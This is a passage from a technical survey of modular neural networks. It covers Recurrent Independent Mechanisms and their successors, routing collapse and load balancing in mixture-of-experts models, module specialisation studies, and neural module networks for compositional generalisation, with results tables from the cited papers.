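|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5,400 | 2,500 | 46% |
| RIMs, 3 of 6 active | 5,300 | 3,800 | 72% |
| RIMs, 6 of 6 active | 5,500 | 2,700 | 49% |
| RIMs without input attention | 5,400 | 3,200 | 59% |

All four networks do about equally well in training, so a difference in general skill can't explain the difference under disturbance. With all six modules active, the network loses nearly all of its advantage over the LSTM. Goyal and colleagues report a spread of at most 400 for the disturbed rewards, which is too small to account for the gap between three and six active modules. It is unclear why removing input attention did less damage than keeping it and activating every module.

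Goyal and colleagues also tested RIMs on a domain shift in translation. They trained models on parliamentary text and news, then tested them on transcripts of talks. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, RIMs scored 23.7, a transformer 22.9 and an LSTM 21.3. When the models had to learn French as well as German, RIMs rose to 24.2 and the LSTM fell to 20.4, while the transformer hardly changed. This fits the idea that modules reduce interference between tasks. The evidence for robustness is weaker because there are no scores on parliamentary text and news to compare with, so RIMs may simply have translated better in both domains.

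### Atari scores

Goyal and colleagues also replaced the LSTM in a game-playing agent with RIMs and trained it on Atari games. The new agent had a higher average score than the LSTM agent in 35 of the 41 games in their table, a lower one in five, and the same one in Pong. Some differences were very large. The new agent scored 230,000 in Demon Attack, compared with about 26,000 for the LSTM agent, but only 1,800 in Kangaroo, compared with 13,000.

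These scores don't directly test distribution shift, because the agents were scored on the same games they trained on. Goyal and colleagues include them because an agent's data change as it improves and reaches new parts of a game, so a network that generalises better should learn faster. That is plausible, but a higher score could equally come from better memory or easier training.

Removing input attention lowered the Atari results substantially, but the agent still beat the LSTM. As in the copying task, then, part of the improvement doesn't depend on routing. The number of active modules made little difference. (The paper's main text describes five active modules as slightly better than four, and a caption in the appendix describes them as slightly worse.)

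A small transfer experiment bears more directly on shift. Pretraining on three games improved learning on nine of twelve other games for agents with RIMs, and on three of the twelve for agents with an LSTM. The figure was eight for progressive networks, an older method that adds a new set of parameters for each task. Goyal and colleagues call the RIMs result very preliminary.

### What the successors changed

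For bidirectional RIMs (BRIMs), Mittal and colleagues arranged the modules in two layers and let those in the lower layer read from the upper layer as well as from the input. Their comparison is useful because they also gave a dense LSTM a second layer, attention, and feedback from the upper layer to the lower one. The table combines their accuracies with those of RigLSTM. The networks trained on CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs, at 16 by 16 pixels.

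| Model | MNIST 19 × 19 | MNIST 24 × 24 | CIFAR 24 × 24 | CIFAR 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 42.3 | 25.2 | 44.0 | 32.2 |
| LSTM with all three extras | 40.1 | 20.8 | 54.6 | 43.0 |
| RIMs | 67.1 | 38.1 | 51.4 | 40.1 |
| Two-layer RIMs, no feedback | 72.0 | 50.3 | 54.6 | 46.8 |
| BRIMs | 74.2 | 51.4 | 57.7 | 52.2 |
| RigLSTM | 80.7 | 59.6 | 59.5 | 54.9 |

On the photographs, the dense LSTM with the extras beats plain RIMs, so modules aren't the only way to improve robustness. But BRIMs, which have the same extras and differ from that LSTM mainly in being modular, score 9 points higher than it on the largest photographs and 31 points higher on the largest digits. This comparison is better evidence for modules than the one between RIMs and a plain LSTM, which differ in several ways.

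BRIMs also have limits. Mittal and colleagues trained them to add two marked numbers in a stream of 1,000, then tested them on streams of 2,000 with up to ten marked. With two marked numbers, the BRIMs' error was zero and the LSTM's was 0.08. With ten, the BRIMs' error was 11.9, better than the LSTM's 17.2 but worse than the 9.2 of a baseline that guessed the sum given only how many numbers to add.

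Attention weights in BRIMs can also show when the input has become unreliable. As Mittal and colleagues replaced more of a photograph's pixels with random values, the modules put more weight on the upper layer and less on the input. But the weights don't reveal what the upper layer contributed.

In *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Madan, Ke and colleagues (2021) train the router and the modules at different speeds.

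The modules learn faster than the two attention mechanisms. An inner loop updates the parameters of the active modules over short stretches of experience. An outer loop updates only the attention parameters, over stretches four times as long. The idea is that the right way to connect pieces of knowledge changes less often than the pieces themselves.

Madan and colleagues trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small room, then tested them in larger rooms without further training. In the first larger room, the agent with the two-speed method and the one with an LSTM always succeeded, while the one with ordinary RIMs succeeded 89% of the time. In a still larger room, success rates fell to 47% with the two-speed method, 19% with the LSTM and 2% with ordinary RIMs. Ordinary RIMs were clearly less robust to this shift than the LSTM, a dense network.

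The two-speed schedule may account for much of the 47%, because it also helped an LSTM learn, and the transfer test didn't include an LSTM trained that way. Learning slowed when Madan and colleagues reversed the schedule, making attention fast and the modules slow. Simply giving attention a lower learning rate didn't work either.

Two other successors restrict the messages modules can send one another. *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication in Structured Architectures Enhances Generalization* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues) cuts each message into G segments and replaces each segment with the nearest of L learned codes. With 15 segments and 30 codes, about 1.4 × 10²² messages are possible. A slightly distorted message usually has the same nearest codes, so the distortion doesn't reach the receiving module.

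Discrete messages clearly helped RIMs on an adding task with longer gaps than in training. On enlarged MNIST digits, Liu and colleagues describe the improvement as moderate. They also prove a tighter bound on the error with discrete messages, but the bound compares a sample with the distribution it came from, so it doesn't cover distribution shift. They note that the method helps less if the modules haven't already specialised well.

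*Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) replaces direct communication between modules with a small shared memory. Active modules write to the memory, attention determines how much each contributes, and then all modules read from it. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of modules, rather than with the square of that number, as it does when every module reads from every other.

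The shared memory limits communication, which can help a lot, but only if the memory is the right size. On bouncing balls, SCOFF, a relative of RIMs, was scored on how cleanly it assigned different balls to different parts of its state, with 1 being perfect. It scored 0.28 without the shared memory, 0.15 with two memory slots, 0.92 with five and 0.35 with ten. Prediction error was also lowest with five slots. With RIMs, the shared memory improved transfer between pairs of Atari games, by a median of 13% on the first game and 11% on the second.

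RigLSTM makes several changes at once. It turns the input into six different versions, and each module selects among them. Its modules also read one another's states before updating their own, whereas modules in RIMs do so afterwards. Wang and colleagues argue that a module in RIMs that has been inactive for a while updates without information about the others' recent activity. They also object that all modules in RIMs receive the same input, multiplied by different amounts. That follows from the formula above, in which every module shares the matrix U, but the objection fails if each module has separate attention weights, as the appendix to the RIM paper describes.

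Wang and colleagues' ablations on MNIST separate the effect of routing from the effect of the other changes:

| Version of RigLSTM | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 89.5 | 80.7 | 59.6 |
| All modules active | 91.1 | 77.1 | 54.0 |
| Active modules chosen at random | 84.1 | 73.3 | 50.4 |
| Same input for every module | 86.3 | 55.3 | 35.8 |

Choosing modules at random lowers performance by 7 to 9 points on the two larger sizes, so the learned choice contributes. But the random version still does about as well as the original RIMs at 19 by 19 and better at 24 by 24. Giving every module the same input lowers performance far more. At least in this design, most of the robustness comes from what the modules receive rather than from which modules are active.

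### Outside tests and recent work

The papers on BRIMs, two-speed learning, discrete messages and the shared memory all have Goyal and Bengio among their authors, as the original does. RigLSTM comes from a different group, which makes its comparisons the nearest thing to an outside test of RIMs. Its MNIST figures for RIMs are the original ones, but Wang and colleagues ran the ball and copying tasks themselves. In copying, after training with 50 blanks, they measured the share of digits reproduced correctly:

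| Digits per step | Blanks in test | LSTM | RIMs | RigLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 25.2% | 95.1% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 400 | 16.1% | 84.9% | 97.7% |
| 8 | 200 | 11.7% | 52.3% | 88.0% |
| 8 | 400 | 10.1% | 42.3% | 84.6% |

A group promoting a rival design also found that Recurrent Independent Mechanisms have a large advantage over an LSTM, and it had no reason to exaggerate that advantage. It did not reproduce the perfect score, however, and accuracy fell much further when each step contained eight digits.

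Other outside tests appear to be scarce, as does recent work on RIMs themselves. *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) uses the modular design of RIMs and BRIMs in an agent that explores its surroundings. *Slot State Space Models* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea underlying RIMs to state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks that handle long sequences efficiently. It divides the state into slots that update independently and exchange information through attention. *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention* (2025) builds on that design and treats strong attention between two slots as a sign that one object affects another.

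Researchers still study the kind of shift that RIMs were meant to handle. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) tests networks on mazes, grid worlds, and bracket sequences longer than those in training. It compares its design with LSTMs, transformers and the state-space model Mamba2, among others, but not with RIMs.

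## Do modules take on separate functions when trained end to end?

Networks of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms can predict bouncing balls well even when their active modules don't track the balls. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* checks for specialization more directly. Mittal and colleagues used synthetic data generated from known rules, so they could see whether each module had learned one of them. They trained about 20,000 models end to end, using the error in the final prediction to train the modules and any learned router together.

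### Data with known rules

In the simplest task, a model receives two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that names one of R rules. Each rule has its own two coefficients, α and β, and the correct output is

y = α(c) · x₁ + β(c) · x₂

If rule 1 has coefficients 2 and −1 and rule 2 has 0.5 and 3, the inputs 1 and 2 should give 0 under rule 1 and 6.5 under rule 2. In the version for attention networks, every token has its own rule, which determines which two other tokens to look up, what to retrieve from them and how to combine the results. In the version for recurrent networks, the rule determines how the state updates and can change at every step. Each version also has a variant where the model predicts only the sign of the output.

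The number of rules ranged from 2 to 32, and each modular network had as many modules as rules, so perfect specialisation means one module per rule.

Mittal and colleagues tested two kinds of distribution shift. One doubled the variance of the inputs, which made large numbers more common. The other changed the sequence length, so attention networks trained on sequences of 10 tokens were tested on sequences of 3 to 30. Both shifts are mild because the rules stay the same and the tests don't combine them in new ways.

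The four models differ in how much help they get with routing:

| Model | Output | What sets the weights pₘ |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | f(x, c) | There are no modules |
| Modular | Σ pₘ fₘ(x, c) | A router that learns from x and c |
| Label-routed | Σ pₘ fₘ(x, c) | A router that learns from c alone |
| Oracle | Σ pₘ fₘ(x, c) | The rule itself: its own module gets 1, the others 0 |

All four networks have roughly the same number of parameters. Mittal and colleagues prove that, with enough capacity, the monolithic network can compute anything the modular one can, the modular one anything the label-routed one can, and the label-routed one anything the oracle can. So if the oracle does better, it's because training finds a better solution, not because the oracle can represent more.

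The formulas also show why the modules might not specialise. The learned routing is soft, so every module can contribute to every answer. Each module also receives the rule label, so one module could learn several rules by itself.

### Measuring collapse and specialisation

Suppose there are three equally common rules and three modules. After training, module 1 handles rules 1 and 2, module 2 handles rule 3, and module 3 is idle. The modules' shares of the work, p(m), are 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

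Mittal and colleagues measure collapse in two ways. The worst-case measure looks only at the least-used module:

Collapse-Worst = 1 − R · min p(m) = 1 − 3 · 0 = 1

The average measure adds up how far the underused modules fall short of an equal share:

Collapse-Avg = R / (R − 1) · Σ max(0, 1/R − p(m)) = 1.5 · 1/3 = 0.5

For specialisation, the main measure uses mutual information, I(m; r), which is how much knowing the rule tells you about which module is active:

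Inverse mutual information = 1 − I(m; r) / log R

In the example, the rule fully determines the module, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the three shares, which is 0.64. Since log 3 is 1.10, the score is 1 − 0.64/1.10 = 0.42. Lower is better on all of these measures.

| Routing | Collapse-Avg | Collapse-Worst | Inverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One module per rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
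| The example | 0.5 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Uniform random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Every rule uses module 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Uniform random routing avoids collapse because it uses all modules equally, but it produces no specialisation. Equal use of the modules is therefore not evidence that they have separate functions.

Two further measures of specialisation are alignment and adaptation. Alignment is the distance between the actual routing and the nearest one-to-one assignment of rules to modules. Adaptation measures whether the modules' shares change to match when the rules become more or less common. If the rules' shares become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the modules in the example get 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the gaps between the two sets of shares add up to 0.6. Adaptation is the measure closest to the weather-station example, because the mix of cases changes while the mechanisms stay the same.

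The scores aren't directly comparable across different numbers of rules. If two rules share a module and every other rule has its own, inverse mutual information is 0.42 with three rules but about 0.01 with 32. Collapse-Worst is 1 in both cases.

### What training found

The oracle had the best score in 61.4% of the comparisons, the label-routed model in 20.5%, the monolithic model in 10.8% and the ordinary modular model in 7.3%. The ordinary modular model scored better than the monolithic model in 59.6% of the comparisons between those two.

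The modular model beats the monolithic one head to head but comes last among the four, probably because modules help most when there are many rules, and in those cases the oracle does better still. When there are few rules, Mittal and colleagues found the monolithic model about as good as the others and sometimes better, so it can win outright. They describe the modular model's lead over the monolithic one as often small. The oracle's lead over the modular model was substantial and grew with the number of rules.

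The pattern was broadly similar on shifted data, but Mittal and colleagues note that scores there often closely followed scores on familiar data. The oracle's advantage under shift may therefore mostly reflect its advantage on familiar data, which makes it weak evidence that specialisation reduces the drop in performance caused by a shift.

Collapse and poor specialisation both worsened as the number of rules grew. With inverse mutual information, this can't be the effect of one or two rules sharing a module, since that costs very little when there are 32. (One caption in the paper describes learned routing as collapsing less than random routing. The main text and the definitions both imply the opposite.)

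The most informative case is the label-routed model, whose router receives only the rule label and so only has to learn a table with one row of weights per rule. It still specialised only marginally better than the ordinary modular model. The problem must lie in how the router and the modules train together, since difficulty in recognising the rule can't explain this result.

A different setup might lead modules to specialize more. Mittal and colleagues used only soft routing, didn't tune the training settings for each model, and didn't penalize collapse, though they suggest such a penalty as a possible remedy. Their training data was unlimited and noise-free, so a shortage of examples can't explain the result.

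*More Experts, Worse Dynamics* (2026) reports much the same failure in a four-expert model trained on a time series that switched between chaotic, oscillating and noisy stretches with clear boundaries. The router sent most time steps to a single expert, whichever kind of stretch they came from. Even a warm-up period with direct supervision didn't prevent this.

### Why collapse reinforces itself

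As the example of the two lines showed, a module that starts slightly ahead gets more training and improves, so the router chooses it more often. Rosenbaum and colleagues describe the result as a local optimum. Early in training every module is bad, so training one module on everything reduces the error, and little pushes the router towards the others. Rosenbaum and colleagues found that a lower learning rate for the router made early training more stable, but they don't regard it as a general solution.

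Specialisation depends on the same kind of amplification. If two experts are identical, the output is the same however the router weights them, so the router has nothing to learn. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) analyses a two-expert case in which small random differences break this symmetry. Presumably, the experts divide the work if each is slightly better on different inputs, but one takes over if it is slightly better on nearly all of them.

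Specialisation can also depend on the amount of training data. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) describes an early analysis by Kang and Oh, in which the experts in a classical mixture stayed unspecialised until the number of training examples passed a critical value. The router then began to divide the inputs among them.

Training is also slow to undo a takeover. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, work out how fast a neglected expert recovers. Take two experts and let p be the neglected expert's routing probability. If using it more would reduce the error at a constant rate a, then under their equations p grows at the rate

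dp/dt = 2a · p²(1 − p)²

The factor p(1 − p) appears twice. The error hardly depends on an expert with a weight of 1%, so the expert's score receives only a small gradient. When the score does rise, the softmax changes the expert's near-zero probability only slightly. Solving the equation shows that, even though the neglected expert is better throughout, it takes about eight times as long to reach 50% from 1% as from 10%, and about nine times as long from 0.1% as from 1%.

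Xu and colleagues also show that, in a simple model whose experts keep learning, no expert's probability falls to zero in the long run, so collapse is very slow to reverse but not permanent. Top-k routing should make collapse harder to reverse because it gives unselected experts no training.

### What load balancing does and does not fix

The usual remedy is a penalty on uneven use. *LoRA-Mixer* (2025) gives the standard form as

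penalty = α · Σ p̄ᵢ f̄ᵢ

where p̄ᵢ is expert i's average routing probability, f̄ᵢ is the fraction of inputs for which it ranks first, and α sets the strength. A common simplification replaces the product with p̄ᵢ². With α = 1, the earlier example then has a penalty of (2/3)² + (1/3)² + 0² = 0.56, while equal use has 0.33, the minimum for three modules.

The penalty does prevent experts from falling idle. In *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025), language models trained without any balancing ended up using only some of their experts. Models trained with the standard penalty used all of them, as did models trained with an alternative that keeps the router's vectors close to perpendicular.

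*LoRA-Mixer* points out that equal use minimises the simplified penalty and concludes that the penalty hinders specialisation. That doesn't follow in general, because balancing limits how much each module is used but doesn't determine what it learns. If the rules are equally common, for example, one module per rule also gives equal use. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) similarly proves that, with one expert per token, perfectly balanced routing can exist even when the experts are strongly specialised.

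The penalty conflicts with correct routing when some kinds of input are more common than others. If the three rules make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data, correct routing has a penalty of 0.46, and the penalty pushes the router to send some inputs to the wrong module. It can also do harm when a training system applies it separately to the small share of data on each device. *Function Over Form* (2026) reports that Qiu and colleagues found that this forces an even spread within each share and hinders specialisation, and that they proposed balancing across all the devices together.

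The penalty's other weakness is that it can't distinguish correct routing from random routing. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, use a loss that can. It is the average entropy of the routing for each input, which is low when the choice is decisive, minus the entropy of the modules' overall shares, which is high when use is equal. For the four kinds of routing in the earlier table, the two losses come to:

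| Routing | Balance penalty | Rossigneux and Haroun's loss |
|---|---|---|
| One module per rule | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| The example | 0.56 | −0.64 |
| Uniform random | 0.33 | 0 |
| Every rule uses module 1 | 1 | 0 |

The new loss is the negative of the mutual information between inputs and modules. It is therefore close to what Mittal and colleagues measured, but using it in training doesn't require knowing the rules. However, it rewards any decisive and even division of the inputs, including an arbitrary one. Whether the division is meaningful depends on the ordinary prediction error.

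Rossigneux and Haroun divided the neurons in one layer of a small 100-class image classifier into 4, 8 or 16 modules and let only the module with the strongest response to each image pass on its output. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance.

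They also trained a version that kept all the modules active during training and selected a single module only at test time. Its modules became associated with particular classes too, but they relied on one another and didn't work well alone. The label "dog module" would correctly describe when one of them responds, but that module couldn't recognise dogs by itself.

*Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026) reports a similar association in image models trained with a balancing penalty. No expert collapsed. Most were strongly tied to one or two classes, and one or two contributed more broadly. Together with Rossigneux and Haroun's results, this suggests that the failures Mittal and colleagues found are partly due to training without encouraging balanced use of the modules. But neither this study nor Rossigneux and Haroun's had known rules to compare the modules with, so they show which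 images the modules respond to, but not whether each module carries out a separate computation.

*Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025) also penalises experts whose outputs are too similar. *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (2025) objects that perpendicular outputs are not the same as specialisation, and notes that the best degree of specialisation is still an open question.

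### Which inputs each module receives

Balancing does not change what information reaches a module. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* that this information determines whether modules specialize. They study linear networks, whose course of training they can solve exactly.

One dataset from Jarvis and colleagues has eight objects, one for every combination of two sizes, two shapes and two colours. Each object also has an identity input, which is on for that object and off for all the others. The network has to produce some outputs that depend on the features and others that are unique to each object. To learn the first kind from the features alone, it needs only three suitable examples. Three objects picked at random are enough 57% of the time, and four are enough 91% of the time. Learning the outputs unique to each object requires all eight.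 They call a network systematic if it keeps the two problems fully separate, because it can then generalise to new objects after training on about half of them.

They prove that a dense network never becomes systematic on any dataset in their family. Gradient descent uses any input that correlates with the correct output, and the identity inputs correlate with it on the training objects. Using a separate module for each kind of output doesn't solve this if the module for feature-based outputs still receives the identity inputs. With one identity input per object, as strong as the feature inputs, their equations imply that 8/9 of that module's trained response comes from the features and 1/9 from the object's identity. With three, the share from identity rises to 3/11. It falls to zero only if the module receives no identity inputs.

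This standard is strict, since a response that is eight-ninths right still has the correct sign, which would be good enough for many purposes. But interference between the two problems also hurt performance in a more realistic test. Jarvis and colleagues placed three handwritten digits side by side and trained image networks to name each digit and also to pick the whole number out of 1,000 labels. A dense network couldn't fully learn the digit task until it had nearly learned the whole-number task, and its digit error on new images stayed well above zero. A network with separate layers for the two tasks, each with half as many filters, got close to zero error on the digits in both training and testing. In this test, separating the outputs was enough for a large benefit, even though both halves received the whole image.

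As with the oracle, the researchers chose the division, so no router had to find it. Also, an expert in a language model receives the token's entire hidden state, so the architecture doesn't filter out irrelevant information.

### When separate structure produces separate function

Separate weights don't always mean separate functions, as *Are Neural Nets Modular?* shows in experiments on dense networks. The paper freezes a trained network and then learns whether to keep or delete each weight. A penalty for keeping weights leaves only those needed for a chosen subtask. When a network had to either add or multiply the same pair of numbers, the two operations used partly different weights, particularly in the middle layers.

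A second network had to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. One adder would have been enough. The table shows accuracy after deleting all the weights that the first pair needed:

| Network | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | 2% | 100% |

The networks had learned addition twice, in two sets of weights. The division depended mainly on where the numbers entered and left the network, and less on the operation. Anyone labelling the two sets would have to call both "addition".

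Béna and Goodman divided their network into two modules in advance and gave each module an image of a handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. The modules therefore needed to share only one bit, whether a digit was odd or even. Each module had 100 neurons, so there were 10,000 possible connections in each direction. On two of three measures, specialisation began to rise only when the network had fewer than 100 of these connections.

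*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), a later version with smaller modules, examines what else affects specialisation. The modules specialised less when the two digits tended to be the same, since recognising one then helped identify the other. They specialised more when they had few neurons or few connections between them. Separate inputs also increased specialisation a great deal. When both modules received both digits, module size mattered most, and the modules specialised once a single one was too small to recognise both.

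Large experts are probably under less of this pressure to specialise. A router can change this by sending different tokens to different experts, which gives them separate inputs, but the result then depends on whether the router divides the tokens sensibly. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* found that separable tasks aren't enough either. Its recurrent networks had to remember two independent streams of information, and the same units responded to both streams unless training penalised the information shared between two groups of units.

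Béna and Goodman also measured specialisation at each time step and found that it changed while the network was running, so a label that fits a module at one step can be wrong a few steps later. Specialisation dropped as soon as the modules exchanged information over many connections. When one digit was visible and the other image was still pure noise, both modules began to specialise in the visible digit. Once the second digit appeared, each module specialised in its own digit, and then specialisation declined again.

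## Can learned modules be recombined for unseen combinations?

Using familiar modules in a new order is the most demanding kind of robustness that modular networks could offer, and probably the most valuable. Ten operations can form 100 sequences of two and 100,000 sequences of five, so a training set will miss most of the longer ones. In principle, a network with a router that could put modules in any order would need to learn only ten good modules, one for each operation. The earlier tests, with extra bouncing balls and longer sequences, are much less demanding.

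A single layer of experts can't deliver it. The router chooses only once, so if the task is to add two numbers and then take the sine, the chosen expert has to do both. Ten operations would need 100 such experts, and the expert for a pair that never occurred in training would have learned nothing. Choosing two experts doesn't help, because the layer adds their outputs, and adding a sum to a sine does not give the sine of the sum. One module has to work on another's result, which takes at least two rounds of selection. (MoE language models have dozens of layers, so they escape this particular limit.)

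### Networks assembled from a question

Neural module networks, which Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016, get the arrangement of their modules from a question about an image. For "Is the green object left of the 2?", one module looks for the green object, another looks for the 2, and a third compares the two results. This arrangement is the layout. Andreas and colleagues derived it from a grammatical analysis of the question, and later versions learned to predict it. (Whether a module labelled "green" really does only that is a separate matter.)

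*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tested which layouts work on new combinations. Each image contains five letters or digits, and the questions have the form "Is A left of B?". With 36 characters and four spatial relations, there are 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, the training questions pair each first character with only one second character, which leaves 144 questions for training and the other 4,896 for testing. Both characters are always in the image, along with decoys that prevent a network from succeeding by attending to only one of them.

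Each network has three modules, one for each word of the question. In the tree layout, the modules for A and B both read the image, and the relation module reads their outputs. In the chain layout, A's module reads the image, B's module reads the output of A's module, and the relation module reads the output of B's module.

The tree answered nearly every new question correctly, even in the hardest version. Two general-purpose networks, MAC and FiLM, got 13.7% and 34.7% wrong, where guessing would get about half wrong. The chain did barely better than guessing, and it still failed badly when each character had 18 partners in training. Yet it easily learned all the questions when they were all in the training set. When five chains were trained on the hardest version, their answers to the new questions hardly agreed.

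This is probably because B's module in the tree receives the same image features whatever the first character is. In the chain, it receives features that A's module has already processed, and it was trained on the outputs of only a few different A's. Giving every module in the chain direct access to the image raised the chain's performance to about that of the general-purpose networks.

In this test, how the modules were wired mattered more than whether they had separate parameters. In one version of the tree, all three modules share their main weights, and the word only rescales some of the numbers passing through. This version generalised about as well as one in which each word has its own weights.

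The researchers had supplied the wiring, however. To see whether training could find it, Bahdanau and colleagues let a network average the answers of a tree and a chain and learn how much weight to give the tree. These are the results for the hardest version:

| Weights | Tree's weight at the start | Tree's weight after training | Errors on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each word | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.9% |
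| Separate for each word | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6% |
| Separate for each word | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2% |
| Shared | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.5% |
| Shared | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| Shared | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.4% |

Training mostly kept whichever layout had the advantage at the start. This makes sense, because both layouts can fit the training questions, so switching would do little to reduce the error on them. In the second row, the network hardly ever erred even though it did not settle on a layout. This can happen if the tree is nearly always right and has a weight of 0.56, because the correct answer then gets more than half the probability whatever the chain contributes.

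In another experiment, the layout was a fixed tree and each module had to learn which words to attend to. With one partner per character, the average error was 27.2%. With two partners it fell to 2.8%, and nine runs out of ten were almost perfect, so the second partner nearly made up for not telling the modules which words to attend to. MAC, a general-purpose network that also attends to the words, still got 9.2% wrong with two partners. It found the right structure by itself only sometimes. In three of its 15 runs on the hardest version, it came to use separate units for the two characters and made only about 0.5% errors.

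### How finely to divide the work

A designer who knows the right layout still has to decide how much each module should do, for instance whether one module should handle all colours or each colour should have its own. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, compared these choices at three stages of the network: the encoder that first processes the image, the modules in the middle, and the classifier that gives the answer. They always supplied the correct layout.

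The main test used handwritten digits that varied in identity, colour, size and brightness, which gives 450 combinations. Training sets always had 210,000 examples but differed in how many of these combinations they included. All the networks scored close to 100% on new images of familiar combinations and much lower on new combinations. The best networks had an intermediate level of modularity, with one image encoder for questions about colour, another for questions about size, and so on. Networks with a single shared encoder did worse, in some cases by about 15 percentage points when the other stages were shared too, and so did networks with a separate encoder for every individual colour or size. Training on ten times as many examples of the same combinations didn't improve generalisation.

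D'Amario and colleagues then tested the idea on CLEVR-CoGenT, a set of rendered scenes in which cubes and cylinders swap colours between training and testing. An existing module network scored 98.0% on familiar combinations and 73.2% on new ones. With encoders divided by type of question, the scores were 94.4% and 77.3%. The gap narrowed from about 25 points to 17, but nearly half of the narrowing came from lower accuracy on familiar combinations. Accuracy rose from 40% to 52% on questions asking for an object's shape, but fell from 89% to 79% on questions about whether two shapes matched.

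Plausibly, an encoder used only for colour can discard shape, and so has less chance to associate the two. But the researchers chose the groups by hand. A pilot experiment also suggested that these networks generalise less well when the training questions cover the possible layouts unevenly.

Ruis and Lake (2022), in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, built a modular network for gSCAN, a task in which an agent in a grid world carries out commands such as "walk to the red small circle cautiously". The network has separate modules for processes such as perception and navigation. With extra training data, it raised exact-match accuracy by 70% and 40% on two tests where earlier methods had done poorly. Ruis and Lake still describe systematic generalisation as very difficult, even on a synthetic benchmark.

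### Two operations in sequence

People specified much of the structure of all these networks. Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) asked in *Attention for Compositional Modularity* whether attention could learn both the modules and the routes between them. Their task is small enough to show which of the two fails.

Each example has five inputs: two random numbers between −1 and 1, the names of two operations, and a constant. The correct answer comes from applying the first operation to the two numbers, then the second operation to that result and the first number. If the numbers are 0.1 and 0.04 and the operations are addition and multiplication, the answer is (0.1 + 0.04) × 0.1 = 0.014. The network learns only from the error in the final answer and is never given the intermediate result, 0.14.

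The full list has 15 operations, including sines, cosines, minima and maxima, and the experiments used between three and all 15 of them. The researchers held out as many pairs for testing as there were operations, so with ten operations, a network trained on 90 of the 100 ordered pairs and was tested on the other ten.

The network has 30 modules and picks one of them at each of two steps, so there are 30 × 30 = 900 possible paths. Every module has a learned vector called its signature. The router turns each signature into a key and the inputs into a query, and applies a softmax to their dot products, as in ordinary attention. The same pool of modules is available at both steps. The four selection methods differ in how they form the query:

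| Method | What the router compares with the modules' keys |
|---|---|
| Cross-attention | A separate query for each of the five inputs; the best match between any input and any module wins |
| Concatenation | One query made from all five inputs joined together |
| Transformer encoder | One query from a small transformer that summarises all five inputs |
| Structural oracle | A query from the relevant input only: the first operation's name at step one, the second's at step two |

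The structural oracle still has to learn which module to use for each operation. Its only advantage is that its choice depends on the operation alone. The oracle in Mittal and colleagues' work has a larger advantage because it is given the correct module.

Giving all the weight to a single module would leave the router with no gradient to learn from. Ostapenko and colleagues avoid this with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to every score and picks the module with the highest total. This is equivalent to drawing a module according to the softmax probabilities of the original scores. Suppose two modules score 2.0 and 1.0 and the noise adds 0.3 and 1.6. The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the second module runs, with a weight of exactly 1. To compute gradients, the network instead treats the weights as 0.43 and 0.57, the softmax of the totals, so the router can learn.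 In testing, the method adds no noise and picks the module with the highest score.

Some versions avoid the random choice by running all 900 paths in training and weighting each path's error by its probability. This lowered the error on familiar pairs for every method except the structural oracle. Running every path would be impractical for longer sequences, since five steps would give 24.3 million paths.

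### Bad modules or bad routes?

When the modules and the router were trained together, only the structural oracle reliably had low error on the held-out pairs, with cross-attention second. All the modular networks did better than a dense network 30 times as wide as a single module, so modularity helped somewhat even when routing was poor.

An error on a new pair could mean that the modules never learned the operations or that the router picked the wrong modules. Ostapenko and colleagues ran two further tests to distinguish these possibilities. In the first, they replaced the learned modules with ready-made ones that each performed one operation perfectly, leaving only the router to train. Again, only the structural oracle specialised perfectly. The next best method, a transformer encoder with an added restriction on its inputs, had a reasonably low error on average. Routing is therefore hard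 to learn even when the modules are perfect.

The second test ignored the router's choice, tried every path through the learned modules on the held-out pairs, and reported the lowest error. For all four selection methods, these errors were no higher than 0.02, while the plot of errors from the routers' own choices extends to 0.7. The errors are squared, so 0.02 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.14. Ostapenko and colleagues conclude that the modules had learned useful operations and that routing was the main problem.

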